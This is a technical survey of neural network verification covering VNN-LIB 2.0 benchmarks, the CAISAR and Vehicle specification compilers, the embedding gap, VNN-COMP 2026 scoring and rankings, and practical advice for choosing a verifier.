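Isomorphic ACAS Xu takes its first word from the same term as the `isomorphic-to` statement and contains 50 networks, five more than the original benchmark, so at least some of them are probably modified copies. Monotonic ACAS Xu probably compares two runs of the same network, because a monotonicity check around one fixed point could have been written in version 1.0. The other two benchmarks have one network each, and their full names refer to non-linear arithmetic and multimodal input.

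The table gives the number of properties each tool proved, followed by the number for which it found a counterexample. Each benchmark has 50 instances, with an average time limit of about 100 seconds. A dash means the tool has no listed result.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | CORA | NNV | n2v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 46 + 4 | 34 + 4 | 40 + 0 | 28 + 4 | – | – |
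| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | 0 + 47 | 0 + 50 | – |
| Adaptive cruise control | 34 + 16 | 32 + 17 | 32 + 17 | – | 18 + 1 | 23 + 16 |
| Smart turn | 0 + 50 | 0 + 50 | – | – | – | – |

The teams behind n2v and SuperSimple also said they entered every benchmark, but neither tool appears in the results for the two ACAS Xu sets. Ladner and colleagues leave out tools that timed out on every instance, so n2v and SuperSimple probably solved none of the instances in those sets.

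The tools found a violation in every monotonicity instance they solved. Nobody trained the original ACAS Xu networks to be monotone, so counterexamples may have been easy to find. The benchmark shows that five tools can read such a query and search for a pair of inputs, but not that they can prove monotonicity when it holds.

Isomorphic ACAS Xu provides the only competition evidence about proofs over several declared networks. α,β-CROWN solved all 50 instances, proving 46 and finding violations in the other four. PyRAT proved the second-most properties but found none of the violations, while Vibecheck and CORA found all four but proved fewer properties. The networks presumably have five inputs each, like the original ACAS Xu networks, so verifiers can make progress by splitting the input region. We therefore can't infer from these results how the tools would perform on two image classifiers.

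They also don't show whether declaring the relationship between the networks made verification faster. To test that, the competition would have had to run the same properties as merged files or without the `isomorphic-to` statements, and it did neither. PyRAT's developers credit the tool's relational zonotopes for its results on the new properties, but the other teams don't explain how they handled multiple networks.

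α,β-CROWN solved all 50 cruise-control instances and found 16 violations, but Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17. So on at least one instance, α,β-CROWN proved a property for which another tool returned an accepted counterexample, and neither tool lost points. This is probably due to the competition's tolerance rule, which gives full points to a counterexample that misses the output condition by no more than 0.0001 but doesn't treat it as evidence against a proof.

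## Writing the property in a higher-level language and compiling it

Even in version 2.0, a VNN-LIB query describes a counterexample instead of the property, lists every pixel separately and uses the network's own units. Several teams have therefore developed languages for stating the property itself and compilers that translate it into queries. The two most developed are CAISAR, which comes from CEA-List, as PyRAT does, and Vehicle, whose designers include Matthew Daggitt of the VNN-LIB 2.0 team.

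### The embedding gap

The first ACAS Xu property concerns an intruder that is far away and much slower than the user's aircraft. Alberti and colleagues write the condition as a distance of at least 55,947.691 feet, a speed of at least 1,145 feet per second for the user's aircraft and a speed of at most 60 feet per second for the intruder. The score for "clear of conflict" must then stay below 1,500.

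Before each run, the surrounding software normalises every input by subtracting a mean and dividing by a range, so the network never receives the original values. Afterwards, the software converts the scores back. The scores have a mean of about 7.52 and a range of about 373.95, so a score of 1,500 corresponds to (1,500 − 7.52)/373.95, or about 3.99, at the network's output. The verifier's query contains 3.99, with no record in the file that it represents a score of 1,500.

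The embedding gap is the difference between a property stated in the user's own quantities and the query on rescaled numbers that a verifier receives. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Vehicle* using three functions: an embedding e that converts the user's quantities into the network's inputs, the network f, and a function u that converts the network's outputs back. The deployed program computes u(f(e(x))), but a verifier proves something about f alone, so someone still has to show that this result implies the property of the whole program.

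Mistakes at this step are easy to make and hard to notice. A robustness example in *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) uses pictures of clothing whose brightness runs from 0 to 1. Normalisation divides by 0.353, so a brightness change of 0.1 becomes about 0.28 at the network's input. A user who forgot this and wrote 0.1 in the query would verify changes in brightness only up to 0.035. The verifier could correctly return unsat, and the user would believe the robustness radius was almost three times the one verified.

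Cordeiro and colleagues describe another problem, with a yes-or-no input that the software encodes as 1 or 0. Allowing exactly these two values requires an "or" in the query, which takes a lot of computation when there are many such inputs or options, so users usually allow the whole range from 0 to 1. A proof for that range covers both real cases, but a counterexample at 0.97 corresponds to neither yes nor no.

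### What users can write

DNNV was an early attempt at a common language. In 2021, verifiers shared few input formats, and two of the thirteen that DNNV supports, Reluplex and Neurify, had their properties written into their code. DNNV reads a property written in DNNP, a small language inside Python, and converts it for the verifier the user picks. It also simplifies networks and can rewrite other properties as robustness properties by adding layers that classify each output as a violation or not. Shriver and colleagues report that DNNV raised verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30 to 74 percent.

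In DNNP, a user can load images with the same Python code that prepared the training data, and can write the normalisation next to the property. But in the clothing example, the variable image is already in the network's units, so the user converts its limits from 0 and 1 to about −0.81 and 2.02. Cordeiro and colleagues describe DNNP as lacking quantifiers ("for every" and "there exists"), although the clothing example starts with `Forall`. *Vehicle* (2022), an early paper on the Vehicle language, objects more specifically that DNNP has no type system and depends on Python's behaviour, which makes it hard to connect to a proof assistant (interactive theorem prover). It also describes Socrates, another early language, as mainly covering robustness and requiring users to write out the network's structure again. However, Socrates can state that at most 10 percent of inputs violate a property,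 which VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot.

A car controller, the running example of Daggitt and colleagues, shows what a newer language offers. The car drives along a straight road six metres wide in a changing crosswind. A network receives the current and previous sensor readings of the car's distance from the centre line, and returns a change in sideways speed. In Vehicle, its specification could look like this:

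```
@network
steer : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [1]

scaled : Tensor Real [2] -> Tensor Real [2]
scaled p = foreach i . (p ! i + 4.0) / 8.0

nearRoad : Tensor Real [2] -> Bool
nearRoad p = forall i . -3.25 <= p ! i <= 3.25

@property
safe : Bool
safe = forall p . nearRoad p =>
  -1.25 < steer (scaled p) ! 0 + 2 * (p ! 0) - p ! 1 < 1.25
```

The vector `p` holds the two readings in metres, and `p ! 0` is the current one. The function `scaled` performs the normalisation. The last lines state the property directly, so the user doesn't have to negate it. An engineer who knows nothing about the network's units can check the numbers. The types include the number of elements, so the compiler rejects a reference to a third reading.

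CAISAR offers much of the same functionality in WhyML, the language of Why3, an established platform for verifying conventional programs. A specification can load several ONNX models and a dataset, name intermediate results, and require a property for every sample in the dataset. WhyML is also typed, but Cordeiro and colleagues note that its types do not include a vector's size, so its type checker cannot catch a wrong size in the same way.

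### How CAISAR moves the specification into a network

CAISAR's compiler looks for calculations that VNN-LIB cannot express and turns them into parts of a network. Alberti and colleagues illustrate this with two networks: nn1 has one input, nn2 has two, and each has one output. The property is that

nn2(nn1(x1), x1 + ε) + nn1(x0) > 0

for all x0, x1 and ε in given ranges. Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB can't express this because the formula does arithmetic on an input, feeds one network's output to another, and uses nn1 twice. CAISAR builds a new network, nn3, as follows:

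1. The inputs of nn3 are the three variables x0, x1 and ε.
2. One operation adds x1 and ε, while a copy of nn1 processes x1.
3. Another operation joins the two results into a list, which becomes the input to nn2.
4. A second copy of nn1 processes x0, and a final addition combines its output with that of nn2.

CAISAR then replaces the left-hand side of the formula with nn3(x0, x1, ε). Existing verifiers can read the resulting query, which needs only a range for each of the three inputs and one line for the violation, `(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))`.

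This automates the merging that users otherwise do by hand, though the verified file is still not the deployed one. It also lets the verifier track a variable that appears in several places. Suppose nn1(x) = ReLU(x) and nn2(a, b) = b − a, with x0 between 0.5 and 1, x1 between 0.2 and 1, and ε between −0.1 and 0.1. Bounding the three terms separately gives a minimum of 0.1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.4, which is too low to prove the property. In nn3, the two occurrences of x1 cancel, leaving x0 + ε, so linear bound propagation can find the true minimum of 0.4.

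The compiler moves only simple arithmetic into the network. ONNX also has an operation for "if … then … else", but few verifiers support it. CAISAR also requires the length of every vector in advance, and it treats each input as a separate number, even though verifiers work best on whole arrays. Alberti and colleagues consider it an open question how much of a specification should go into the network.

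### How Vehicle solves for the network's inputs

Vehicle leaves the network unchanged and rewrites the conditions instead. Daggitt and colleagues distinguish user variables, such as the readings p₀ and p₁ in metres, from network variables, which are the network's actual inputs and outputs. A query can contain only the second kind, so the compiler has to eliminate the first. For the car, it proceeds roughly as follows:

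1. It negates the property, so that the task is to find readings that violate it.
2. It introduces n₀ and n₁ for the network's inputs and y for its output, and records that n₀ = (p₀ + 4)/8 and n₁ = (p₁ + 4)/8.
3. It solves these equations, which gives p₀ = 8n₀ − 4 and p₁ = 8n₁ − 4.
4. It substitutes the solutions everywhere. The range from −3.25 to 3.25 becomes 0.09375 to 0.90625, and y + 2p₀ − p₁ becomes y + 16n₀ − 8n₁ − 4.
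5. It writes one query for each way to violate the property. In the first, y + 16n₀ − 8n₁ is at least 5.25, and in the second it is at most 2.75.

The property holds if both queries are unsat. If either is sat, Vehicle converts the counterexample back into metres. Vehicle has to use two queries because verifiers' own formats often don't support "or", as its *Verifying a specification* explains. A larger specification becomes a tree of queries, and Vehicle combines their answers with "and" and "or".

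Daggitt and colleagues compiled all ten ACAS Xu properties into 42 queries in 0.47 seconds. Images are harder because the equations have an unknown for every pixel, and solving them by standard methods can take time that grows with the cube of that number. Vehicle therefore first tries to solve for the whole image as one unknown, and solves for individual pixels only if that fails. In tests on robustness and monotonicity with 100 to 6,000 inputs, compilation time grew in proportion to their number. When the researchers forced the compiler to work element by element, robustness specifications quickly became impractical to compile.

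The compiler also removes unnecessary analyses of the network. A specification that requires both f(a) > 0 and f(a) < 1 mentions the network twice, but the verifier needs to analyse it only once. Detecting this can take some work, since the two inputs may have different names and be equal only because of a condition elsewhere in the specification.

Vehicle must be able to recover the user's variables from the network's inputs, so a compiler with only a linear equation solver can handle only linear conversions between the two. It also rejects any specification that nests "for every" and "there exists", because no query can express such nesting. Some specifications are over 300 lines long, so the error message shows which part caused the problem.

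| | CAISAR | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Where the user's arithmetic goes | Into a new network | Into the query's conditions |
| File that the verifier checks | A generated network | The original network or networks |
| Tools it can use | Nine, including four neural network verifiers | Marabou, with VNN-LIB 2.0 as a newer target |
| Kinds of model | Neural networks, support vector machines, boosted trees | Neural networks |
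| Use in training | No | Yes, by turning the property into a training objective |
| Export to a proof assistant | No | Yes |

Each approach makes some properties easier for a verifier. For the first ACAS Xu property, Vehicle only changes the constants, which leaves the same small query an expert would write by hand, while CAISAR adds the normalisation to the network. For the car, Vehicle's queries combine inputs and outputs in one inequality, which many tools built for VNN-LIB 1.0 may not accept. CAISAR would compute that combination inside the network, so the query would only compare outputs with constants.

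Daggitt and colleagues write that other high-level languages, including CAISAR, allow only one use of one network and cannot in general include normalisation. For CAISAR, they cite its first paper, *CAISAR* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2022). The claim no longer holds for CAISAR, because its newer version handles both the nn3 example and the ACAS Xu normalisation. CAISAR does support a narrower range of arithmetic.

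### Using the result in a larger proof

The limits of 1.25 and 3.25 in the car's specification come from a proof that the car never leaves the road. The wind speed changes by at most 1 per time step, and each sensor reading is wrong by at most 0.25 metres. From the equations of motion, the car's next position is

2 × current position − previous position + network's output + change in wind speed.

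The property limits the first three terms, but it uses readings instead of true positions. The reading errors can contribute at most 2 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.75, so the next position is less than 1.25 + 0.75 + 1 = 3 metres from the centre, which is on the road. The next reading is then below 3.25, so the condition holds again and the same argument applies at every later step.

Daggitt and colleagues wrote this proof in the proof assistant Agda. Vehicle exports the specification to Agda, where the network appears as a function without a definition. Defining the network itself in Agda would be impractical, since the largest networks verified entirely in a proof assistant have a few hundred neurons. Agda instead accepts the property because Vehicle reports that the verifier proved it.

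Agda may recheck a file several times a minute, so Vehicle cannot run the verifier each time. Instead, it stores the verifier's result with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. If someone retrains the network, the hash no longer matches and the Agda proof fails. Agda does not check the verifier's work or Vehicle's translation, so the proof still relies on both being correct.

*Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* extends the export to Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, though the last two do not yet support the stored results. Its main case study is a medical device in which a network chooses drug doses from five measurements, including the current drug concentration and the patient's weight. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit. Earlier doses are already wearing off when the next one is given, so the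 limit is respected if the current concentration plus the new dose's peak stays below it. The formula for the peak contains exponentials. The researchers proved numerical bounds on these in Rocq, which left a condition simple enough for a neural network verifier.

### What the translation cost in CAISAR's experiments

Alberti and colleagues measured how much embedding the normalisation affects verifiers. They checked two versions of each of the ten ACAS Xu properties, each on one network. The query in the original version already contains rescaled numbers, while the embedded version uses the aircraft's real measurements and CAISAR puts the conversion into the network. The table lists the original version's result first, then the embedded version's, with times in seconds. Most timeouts came after about four minutes.

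| Property | PyRAT | nnenum | Marabou's Python interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proof (8) → proof (11) | Proof (4) → proof (4) | Proof (5) → timeout |
| 2 | Proof (19) → proof (38) | Proof (4) → crash | Proof (26) → timeout |
| 3 | Timeout → timeout | Proof (4) → proof (4) | Timeout → timeout |
| 4 | Proof (25) → timeout | Proof (4) → proof (4) | Proof (36) → counterexample (4) |
| 5 | Timeout → timeout | Proof (4) → proof (5) | Proof (93) → counterexample (5) |
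| 6 | Proof (156) → timeout | Proof (7) → crash | Proof (566) → timeout |
| 7 | Timeout → timeout | Counterexample (119) → crash | Timeout → timeout |
| 8 | Timeout → timeout | Counterexample (4) → counterexample (4) | Counterexample (8) → timeout |
| 9 | Proof (61) → timeout | Proof (6) → proof (9) | Proof (222) → counterexample (5) |
| 10 | Proof (13) → timeout | Proof (4) → proof (5) | Counterexample (151) → counterexample (245) |

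PyRAT proved six properties in the original version but only two in the embedded one. It timed out on property 4, which it had proved in 25 seconds in the original version. The verifier nnenum hardly slowed down, and its answers stayed the same except for three crashes, which Alberti and colleagues attribute to a known bug in how it reads ONNX files.

The two versions describe the same mathematical problem, so PyRAT's lost proofs must come from the encoding. Alberti and colleagues point to the many single-number operations that CAISAR inserts. Most of these should be avoidable. Normalisation and the weighted sum in the network's first layer are both linear, so a compiler could combine them by adjusting that layer's weights and constants. The verifier would then receive a network of the original size. DNNV already merges batch normalisation, a rescaling step inside many networks, into the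 preceding layer in a similar way. The CAISAR experiments do not include this kind of merging, so it is unknown how many of PyRAT's lost proofs it would recover.

More seriously, all four definite answers that Marabou's Python interface gave on the embedded version were counterexamples to properties that nnenum proved. The interface also returned a counterexample to the original version of property 10, which Marabou proved when run directly. Alberti and colleagues suspect rounding, because CAISAR writes numbers in 64-bit precision while these networks use 32 bits, and the interface had warned of numerical problems on property 10. They reported the inconsistency to Marabou's developers. When run directly, Marabou cannot check the embedded version because it does not support the operation that joins values into a list.

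Verifying a translated model can also be slower than using a specialised tool. CAISAR can convert a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, into a network that PyRAT can verify. On all ten robustness queries about handwritten digits, PyRAT gave the same answers as SAVer, a verifier built for these classifiers, but it took about 20 seconds per query, while SAVer took about 0.05. However, SAVer can check only robustness and no longer appears to be under active development.

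### Expressing a property and deciding it

To verify a property, the user must be able to state it precisely in the language, a compiler must translate it into a query that the verifier can read, and the verifier must decide it by returning a correct sat or unsat. According to the announcement of CAISAR 2.0, users of earlier versions could write specifications about several networks, but CAISAR could not translate them into queries. Vehicle has a similar problem with the ARCH-COMP control systems. Its language supports the non-linear specifications that these systems need, but the verifiers that could decide them do not yet read VNN-LIB 2.0.

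Alberti and colleagues tested two properties that CAISAR could express and translate, each involving two networks. The first requires the final class from a chain of two networks to stay the same for each sample in a dataset when every input changes by up to 0.01. With a limit of one hour, nnenum and PyRAT timed out. Marabou's Python interface reported the property as invalid, but that answer is weak evidence because the interface also gave false counterexamples on ACAS Xu. The second property requires two networks with five inputs, each between 0 and 1, to give outputs that are equal up to δ = 0.125. Every verifier they tried timed out. They present both properties as illustrations, so these results don't measure how often such queries fail.

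### Is verification a programming-language problem?

Cordeiro and colleagues argue that it is. Their model is conventional software, where programmers state requirements in an expressive language and a compiler generates the queries for a solver. They list five things that neural network verification needs from language research:

- specification languages with a precisely defined meaning;
- support for the embedding gap;
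- proofs that apply to the program as it actually runs, including its rounding;
- proof certificates;
- training and verification that work from the same specification.

By their count, no existing tool provides all five. Their ideal is a single language for specifying, training and verifying a network. As a more realistic first step, they propose a common specification language whose compiler calls existing tools through precisely defined interfaces.

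CAISAR's experiments support part of this argument. Faster search would not have corrected a forgotten rescaling, and precise interfaces should prevent errors like the disagreement between Marabou and its Python interface. PyRAT's lost proofs show that a compiler's quality affects speed as well as convenience.

The timeouts on the chain and on equality count against the stronger claim that verification is mainly a language problem. CAISAR had already solved the language problem in both cases, and nnenum, which handled embedded normalisation well, still could not decide the chain. In Cordeiro and colleagues' table, α,β-CROWN has none of the five features, yet it won the main track of VNN-COMP in 2026. Teuber and colleagues' large gains on equivalence also came from a better algorithm, differential verification.

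That algorithm needs to know which neurons correspond. A VNN-LIB 2.0 query can declare this, but CAISAR's merged network doesn't record it. The high scores on the isomorphic ACAS Xu benchmark, which probably consists of such queries, suggest that current verifiers can handle questions about two small networks, although the networks and properties differ from CAISAR's.

A timeout on a compiled specification can therefore mean that the property is too hard for the verifier or that the compiler made it harder than necessary. Running the same property with the rescaling done by hand, as Alberti and colleagues did for ACAS Xu, can help distinguish the two.

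## Comparing and choosing verifiers

A query that times out in one verifier may be easy for another. On the first ACAS Xu instance of VNN-COMP 2026, nnenum found a proof in 1 second and NNV took 98 seconds. The competition is the broadest comparison of current tools, but its ranking adds up results on benchmarks that the entrants voted for, and each team chose the settings for its own tool. A user with one network and one kind of property needs to see the results on each benchmark and the settings used, as well as the total score.

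### How the competition scores tools

The organisers run all tools on rented Amazon servers that cost the same. A team can choose 64 virtual processors without a GPU, 32 with a 24-gigabyte GPU, or 8 with a 16-gigabyte GPU. In 2026, ten of the thirteen tools used the 24-gigabyte GPU. The other three ran without a GPU and finished ninth, eleventh and twelfth.

Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance. The limits within a benchmark should total at most six hours, although Ladner and colleagues list totals of 15 hours for LinearizeNN and 11.5 for ml4acopf. The organisers also measure each tool's start-up time, which ranged from 0.9 to 10.9 seconds, and allow for it in the limits.

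A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and a timeout, crash or "unknown" earns nothing. The tool with the most points on a benchmark scores 100, and the others score proportionally. Suppose tool A gives 60 correct answers and tool B gives 50 correct answers and one wrong one. Tool A has 600 points and scores 100. Tool B has 500 − 150 = 350 points and scores 350/600 × 100 = 58.3. A tool that gave 35 correct answers and no wrong ones would tie with tool B.

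On SoundnessBench, a set of 60 synthetic tests with hidden counterexamples, α,β-CROWN solved 59 tests but got the other one wrong, which left it with 440 points. Vibecheck solved only 53 but made no mistakes, and won the benchmark with 530 points. α,β-CROWN's final score was therefore 83.0, its points as a percentage of Vibecheck's.

A tool with negative points on a benchmark scores 0 on it. Its overall score is the sum of its benchmark scores, so the maximum for the 24 benchmarks in the main track (officially "regular") is 2,400.

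### The 2025 and 2026 rankings

The table shows the main-track results for 2026 and each tool's place in 2025. The "wrong" column also includes claimed violations without a valid counterexample.

| Place in 2026 | Tool | Score | Correct answers (of 3,373) | Wrong | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 | – |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 | 3 |
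| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 | 2 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 | – |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 | – |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 | – |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 | – |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 | 6 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 | 7 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 | – |

Ladner and colleagues write that eleven teams took part but list thirteen tools, probably because Stony Brook University entered both Vibecheck and nnenum, and Vanderbilt University entered both NNV and n2v.

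The same three tools led the extended track, where α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600, Vibecheck 574 and PyRAT 478.

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck in two months with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which wrote the code. It still finished second, ahead of tools that research groups had developed for years.

Some rankings depended on the scoring rules. On safeNLP, NeuralSAT answered 963 of 1,080 queries correctly, but the organisers counted 86 others as wrong, so it scored 0. If those 86 had been timeouts, it would have scored 89.2 and finished third overall, 1.1 points ahead of PyRAT. When Kaulen and colleagues applied a second scoring scheme to the 2025 results, NNV and nnenum swapped places. Agate's last place is weak evidence about its method, because a late bug made its counterexamples invalid.

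### How the choice of benchmarks affects the score

A benchmark enters the main track only if the teams behind at least half of the participating tools vote for it. Benchmarks that test properties few tools support are therefore likely to end up in the extended track, which doesn't affect the main ranking.

Entrants can also propose benchmarks, and the α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24. The results don't suggest that this helped the tool win. It came first or tied for first on all of the other 17 benchmarks, and lost points only on three that its team had proposed: SoundnessBench, TinyImageNet and ViT.

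Several benchmark proposers remove easy instances. For CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet, the α,β-CROWN team left out every image that CROWN, the tool's basic bound propagation method, could already verify. For ViT, it also left out images on which an attack succeeded. This keeps the benchmarks hard, but it makes simple methods look worse than they would on ordinary data. SuperSimple, which relies on CROWN and an optimised version of it, verified no instances on CIFAR100 or TinyImageNet but solved 149 of 150 on MalBeWare, a benchmark of malware classifiers.

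Kaulen's choice of hard instances for Challenging Certified Training has a similar effect. α,β-CROWN timed out on 5 percent of the candidates, but those timeouts make up 30 percent of the benchmark. A verifier run on every image in a test set will therefore usually have a much higher success rate than in the competition.

Filtering out instances with known counterexamples can also hide wrong proofs. ACT returned proofs for all 200 ViT instances, while α,β-CROWN returned 123 and so scored 61.5. ACT may have a better method for these networks, although it solved only a quarter of the CIFAR100 instances and gave wrong answers on two other benchmarks. Because most of the known counterexamples were removed, the ViT results can't show whether all 200 proofs are correct, and the benchmark's proposers warn that it may not reveal soundness problems.

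### Missing benchmarks and rare properties

A tool that skips a benchmark gets no points for it, which lowers the rank of specialised tools. Bright, which supports only ReLU networks, entered 11 benchmarks and placed seventh overall. It matched or beat fifth-placed NNV on all 11, and its total of 1,000.5 on them was slightly above PyRAT's 995.4 and NeuralSAT's 948.0. Bright's developers chose benchmarks that suited their tool, but an ordinary ReLU classifier also suits it, so the overall rank is misleading for a user who has one.

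Unusual properties have the opposite problem of affecting the total score too little, because each benchmark contributes at most 100 of the 2,400 points. On LSNC-ReLU, which concerns the stability of a controlled quadrotor, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 instances. PyRAT came third overall but found only 8 counterexamples and no proofs on this benchmark. Relational properties are just as poorly represented. Of the main-track benchmarks with descriptions, only NN4Sys has queries that compare two varying inputs. Collins RUL checks monotonicity, but only around a known point. α,β-CROWN solved all 194 NN4Sys instances, while NNV solved 31.

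Many tools are also better at finding proofs than counterexamples, or the reverse. On Collins RUL, CORA proved all 45 true properties but found none of the 17 counterexamples. On ReluSplitter, n2v found all 24 counterexamples but only 9 of the 96 proofs.

### Tuning, speed and kinds of guarantee

Competition teams may tune their tools for each benchmark. NNV's developers choose the sequence of methods based on the size of the network and its input, while NeuralSAT's developers say that it needs no tuning. The α,β-CROWN team keeps its competition entry separate from the main version, which it recommends for all other purposes, so users who download the recommended version are not running exactly the code that won. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning as one idea for future competitions.

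The competition stopped giving a bonus for speed in 2025. NNV's 98-second proof on the first ACAS Xu instance earned the same 10 points as nnenum's 1-second proof. For anyone with thousands of queries, the published running times matter as well as the scores.

Unsat answers also earn the same score whether or not they are proven. SobolBox got full marks on LinearizeNN, although its unsat answers are based on sampling. NNV and n2v mainly use sound methods, but both also offer a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The developers don't specify in their descriptions which competition answers came from the statistical method.

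### Running tools without tuning

König, Bosman and colleagues (2024), in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification*, tested verifiers with default settings, as an ordinary user would. They collected 79 image classifiers from earlier research, 41 for MNIST and 38 for CIFAR-10, and checked local robustness around 100 images per network. They ran eight complete verifiers with a limit of one hour per query. These runs took about 16 years of processor time and one year of GPU time.

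The table shows how many queries each verifier solved on the ReLU networks without max-pooling layers, with ε = 0.012. There were 2,500 queries for each dataset. β-CROWN is part of the α,β-CROWN framework.

| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |
| At least one of these three | GPU | 2,308 | 2,364 |
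| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaBSB | CPU | 358 | 307 |
| At least one of these five | CPU | 1,913 | 972 |

No verifier was best on both datasets. BaDNB solved the most CIFAR-10 queries but only about half as many MNIST queries as β-CROWN. The two columns also measure different abilities, because almost all the solved MNIST queries ended in proofs, while 2,262 of the 2,364 solved CIFAR-10 queries ended in counterexamples.

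König and colleagues calculated each tool's marginal contribution, the number of queries that would become unsolved if a user dropped that tool from the set. This measure can undervalue a good tool. If two tools solve the same ten queries, dropping either one loses nothing, so both have a marginal contribution of zero. The Shapley value avoids this by averaging a tool's contribution over every order in which a user could add the tools, which gives each tool in this example a value of five. On MNIST, β-CROWN had a marginal contribution of almost zero among the GPU tools, but it had the highest Shapley value.

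The table only partly supports König and colleagues' conclusion that the leading verifiers strongly complement one another. Adding the other two GPU tools to the best one gains 61 queries on MNIST and 32 on CIFAR-10, less than 3 percent each. Picking BaDNB instead of β-CROWN for MNIST loses more than 1,000. Trying several tools is therefore useful mainly for finding out which one suits the network.

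All 1,312 of BaDNB's failures on MNIST were errors, many of them caused by unsupported network structures, so its weak result there had little to do with its verification method. Each of the five CPU tools also stopped with an error on at least 1,400 CIFAR-10 queries. König and colleagues ran those tools through the translation program DNNV, which may have caused some of the errors.

The choice was narrower still for networks with activation functions other than ReLU. On MNIST networks with tanh, VeriNet solved 556 of 600 queries and β-CROWN solved 319. On CIFAR-10 networks with tanh, β-CROWN solved 497 and VeriNet solved none. As the radius ε grew from 0.004 to 0.04, Marabou went from one of the weaker CPU tools on MNIST to one of the most competitive.

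Because GPUs cost more than CPUs, König and colleagues repeated the comparison with equal budgets. At Amazon's prices, an hour on their CPU server cost as much as about 77 seconds on the GPU server. With that limit, β-CROWN solved 2,245 MNIST queries, two fewer than in a full hour, which is a good reason to begin with short time limits.

When König and colleagues applied the same analysis to the results of VNN-COMP 2022, β-CROWN dominated the other GPU tools. They attribute the difference mainly to the competition's smaller range of networks, as its local-robustness benchmarks included 17 image classifiers. Tuning could also explain the difference, because the competing teams had adapted their tools to the benchmarks. The two studies differ in both respects, so comparing them can't separate the two causes.

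The tools in this study are now several years old. In 2026, α,β-CROWN left only 209 of the 3,373 main-track instances unsolved, so adding other verifiers would have raised the number solved by less than 7 percent. Without tuning, α,β-CROWN may leave more instances for other verifiers to solve on unfamiliar networks.

### Making old benchmarks harder

As verifiers improve, many benchmarks stop distinguishing between them. In 2026, for example, nine tools solved every LinearizeNN instance. Li and Nguyen (2025) observe in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* that many existing instances have become trivial, while the hard ones often remain unsolvable. Earlier attempts to fix this typically retrained or distilled the networks, which changes the functions they compute and may change the correct answers.

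Their tool, ReluSplitter, keeps the function and makes it harder to analyse. It takes an existing network and property, and rewrites the network so that some stable neurons become unstable. The two-neuron network from the first section shows how this is possible. At ε = 0.1, the sum s = x₁ + x₂ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the first neuron is always active. Now replace that neuron with

h₁ = ReLU(1 + ReLU(s − 1) − ReLU(1 − s)).

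The two inner terms always differ by s − 1, so h₁ is still ReLU(s) for every input. But both inner neurons are unstable, because s − 1 and 1 − s can each be positive or negative. The best linear bound on the margin falls from 0.6 to 0.5, which is still enough for a proof. In a large network, however, such losses accumulate, and every new unstable neuron adds another case for branch and bound to split.

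Because the function is unchanged, any known answer for the original instance also applies to the new one. The competition's ReluSplitter benchmark mixes original instances from four older benchmarks with harder versions of them, and allows verifiers three times as long on the harder versions.

In 2026, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, so the benchmark was too easy to separate them. NeuralSAT and ACT solved 108 each, PyRAT 94, Bright 82 and NNV 57. The differences were mostly in proofs, as one would expect from looser bounds. However, the added neurons are artificial, so success on this benchmark may not carry over to networks that are hard for other reasons.

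For most hard instances, nobody knows the correct answer unless some tool finds it. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference, constructs instances that are robust by design, so every answer can be scored exactly. Tests on these instances exposed a programming error and several problems with numerical tolerances in popular verifiers.

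### Choosing a verifier for a particular query

The competition and König and colleagues' study both suggest ruling out unsuitable tools before comparing speed.

1. Match the property. Find the benchmark closest to it and look at that benchmark's results, not the overall ranking. For a query with several networks, start with the tools that solved the isomorphic ACAS Xu instances: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Vibecheck and CORA. The `vnnfilter` program can help to find others.

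2. Match the operators. Give each candidate the actual ONNX file with two easy queries, one that should be unsat because its input region is tiny, and one that should be sat because its region contains a known violation. This quickly reveals unsupported layers and queries written the wrong way round.

3. Match the number type. A user who needs a guarantee about the deployed floating-point program has few options. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) reports that the library α,β-CROWN uses for its bounds ignores rounding errors. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only when it runs on a CPU, but they entered it on a GPU server in 2026. Software verifiers can analyse a network as program code, including its rounding, but they struggle with the task. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the best of them, CBMC, correctly solved 371 of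 912 instances with 15 minutes for each. Across all the tools tested, most verdicts were inconclusive and 3 percent were wrong.

4. Check the licence and hardware. CORA and NNV need MATLAB, and several other tools need the commercial solver Gurobi for at least some tasks. PyRAT is closed source but free for academic research. The developers of n2v describe it as fully open source.

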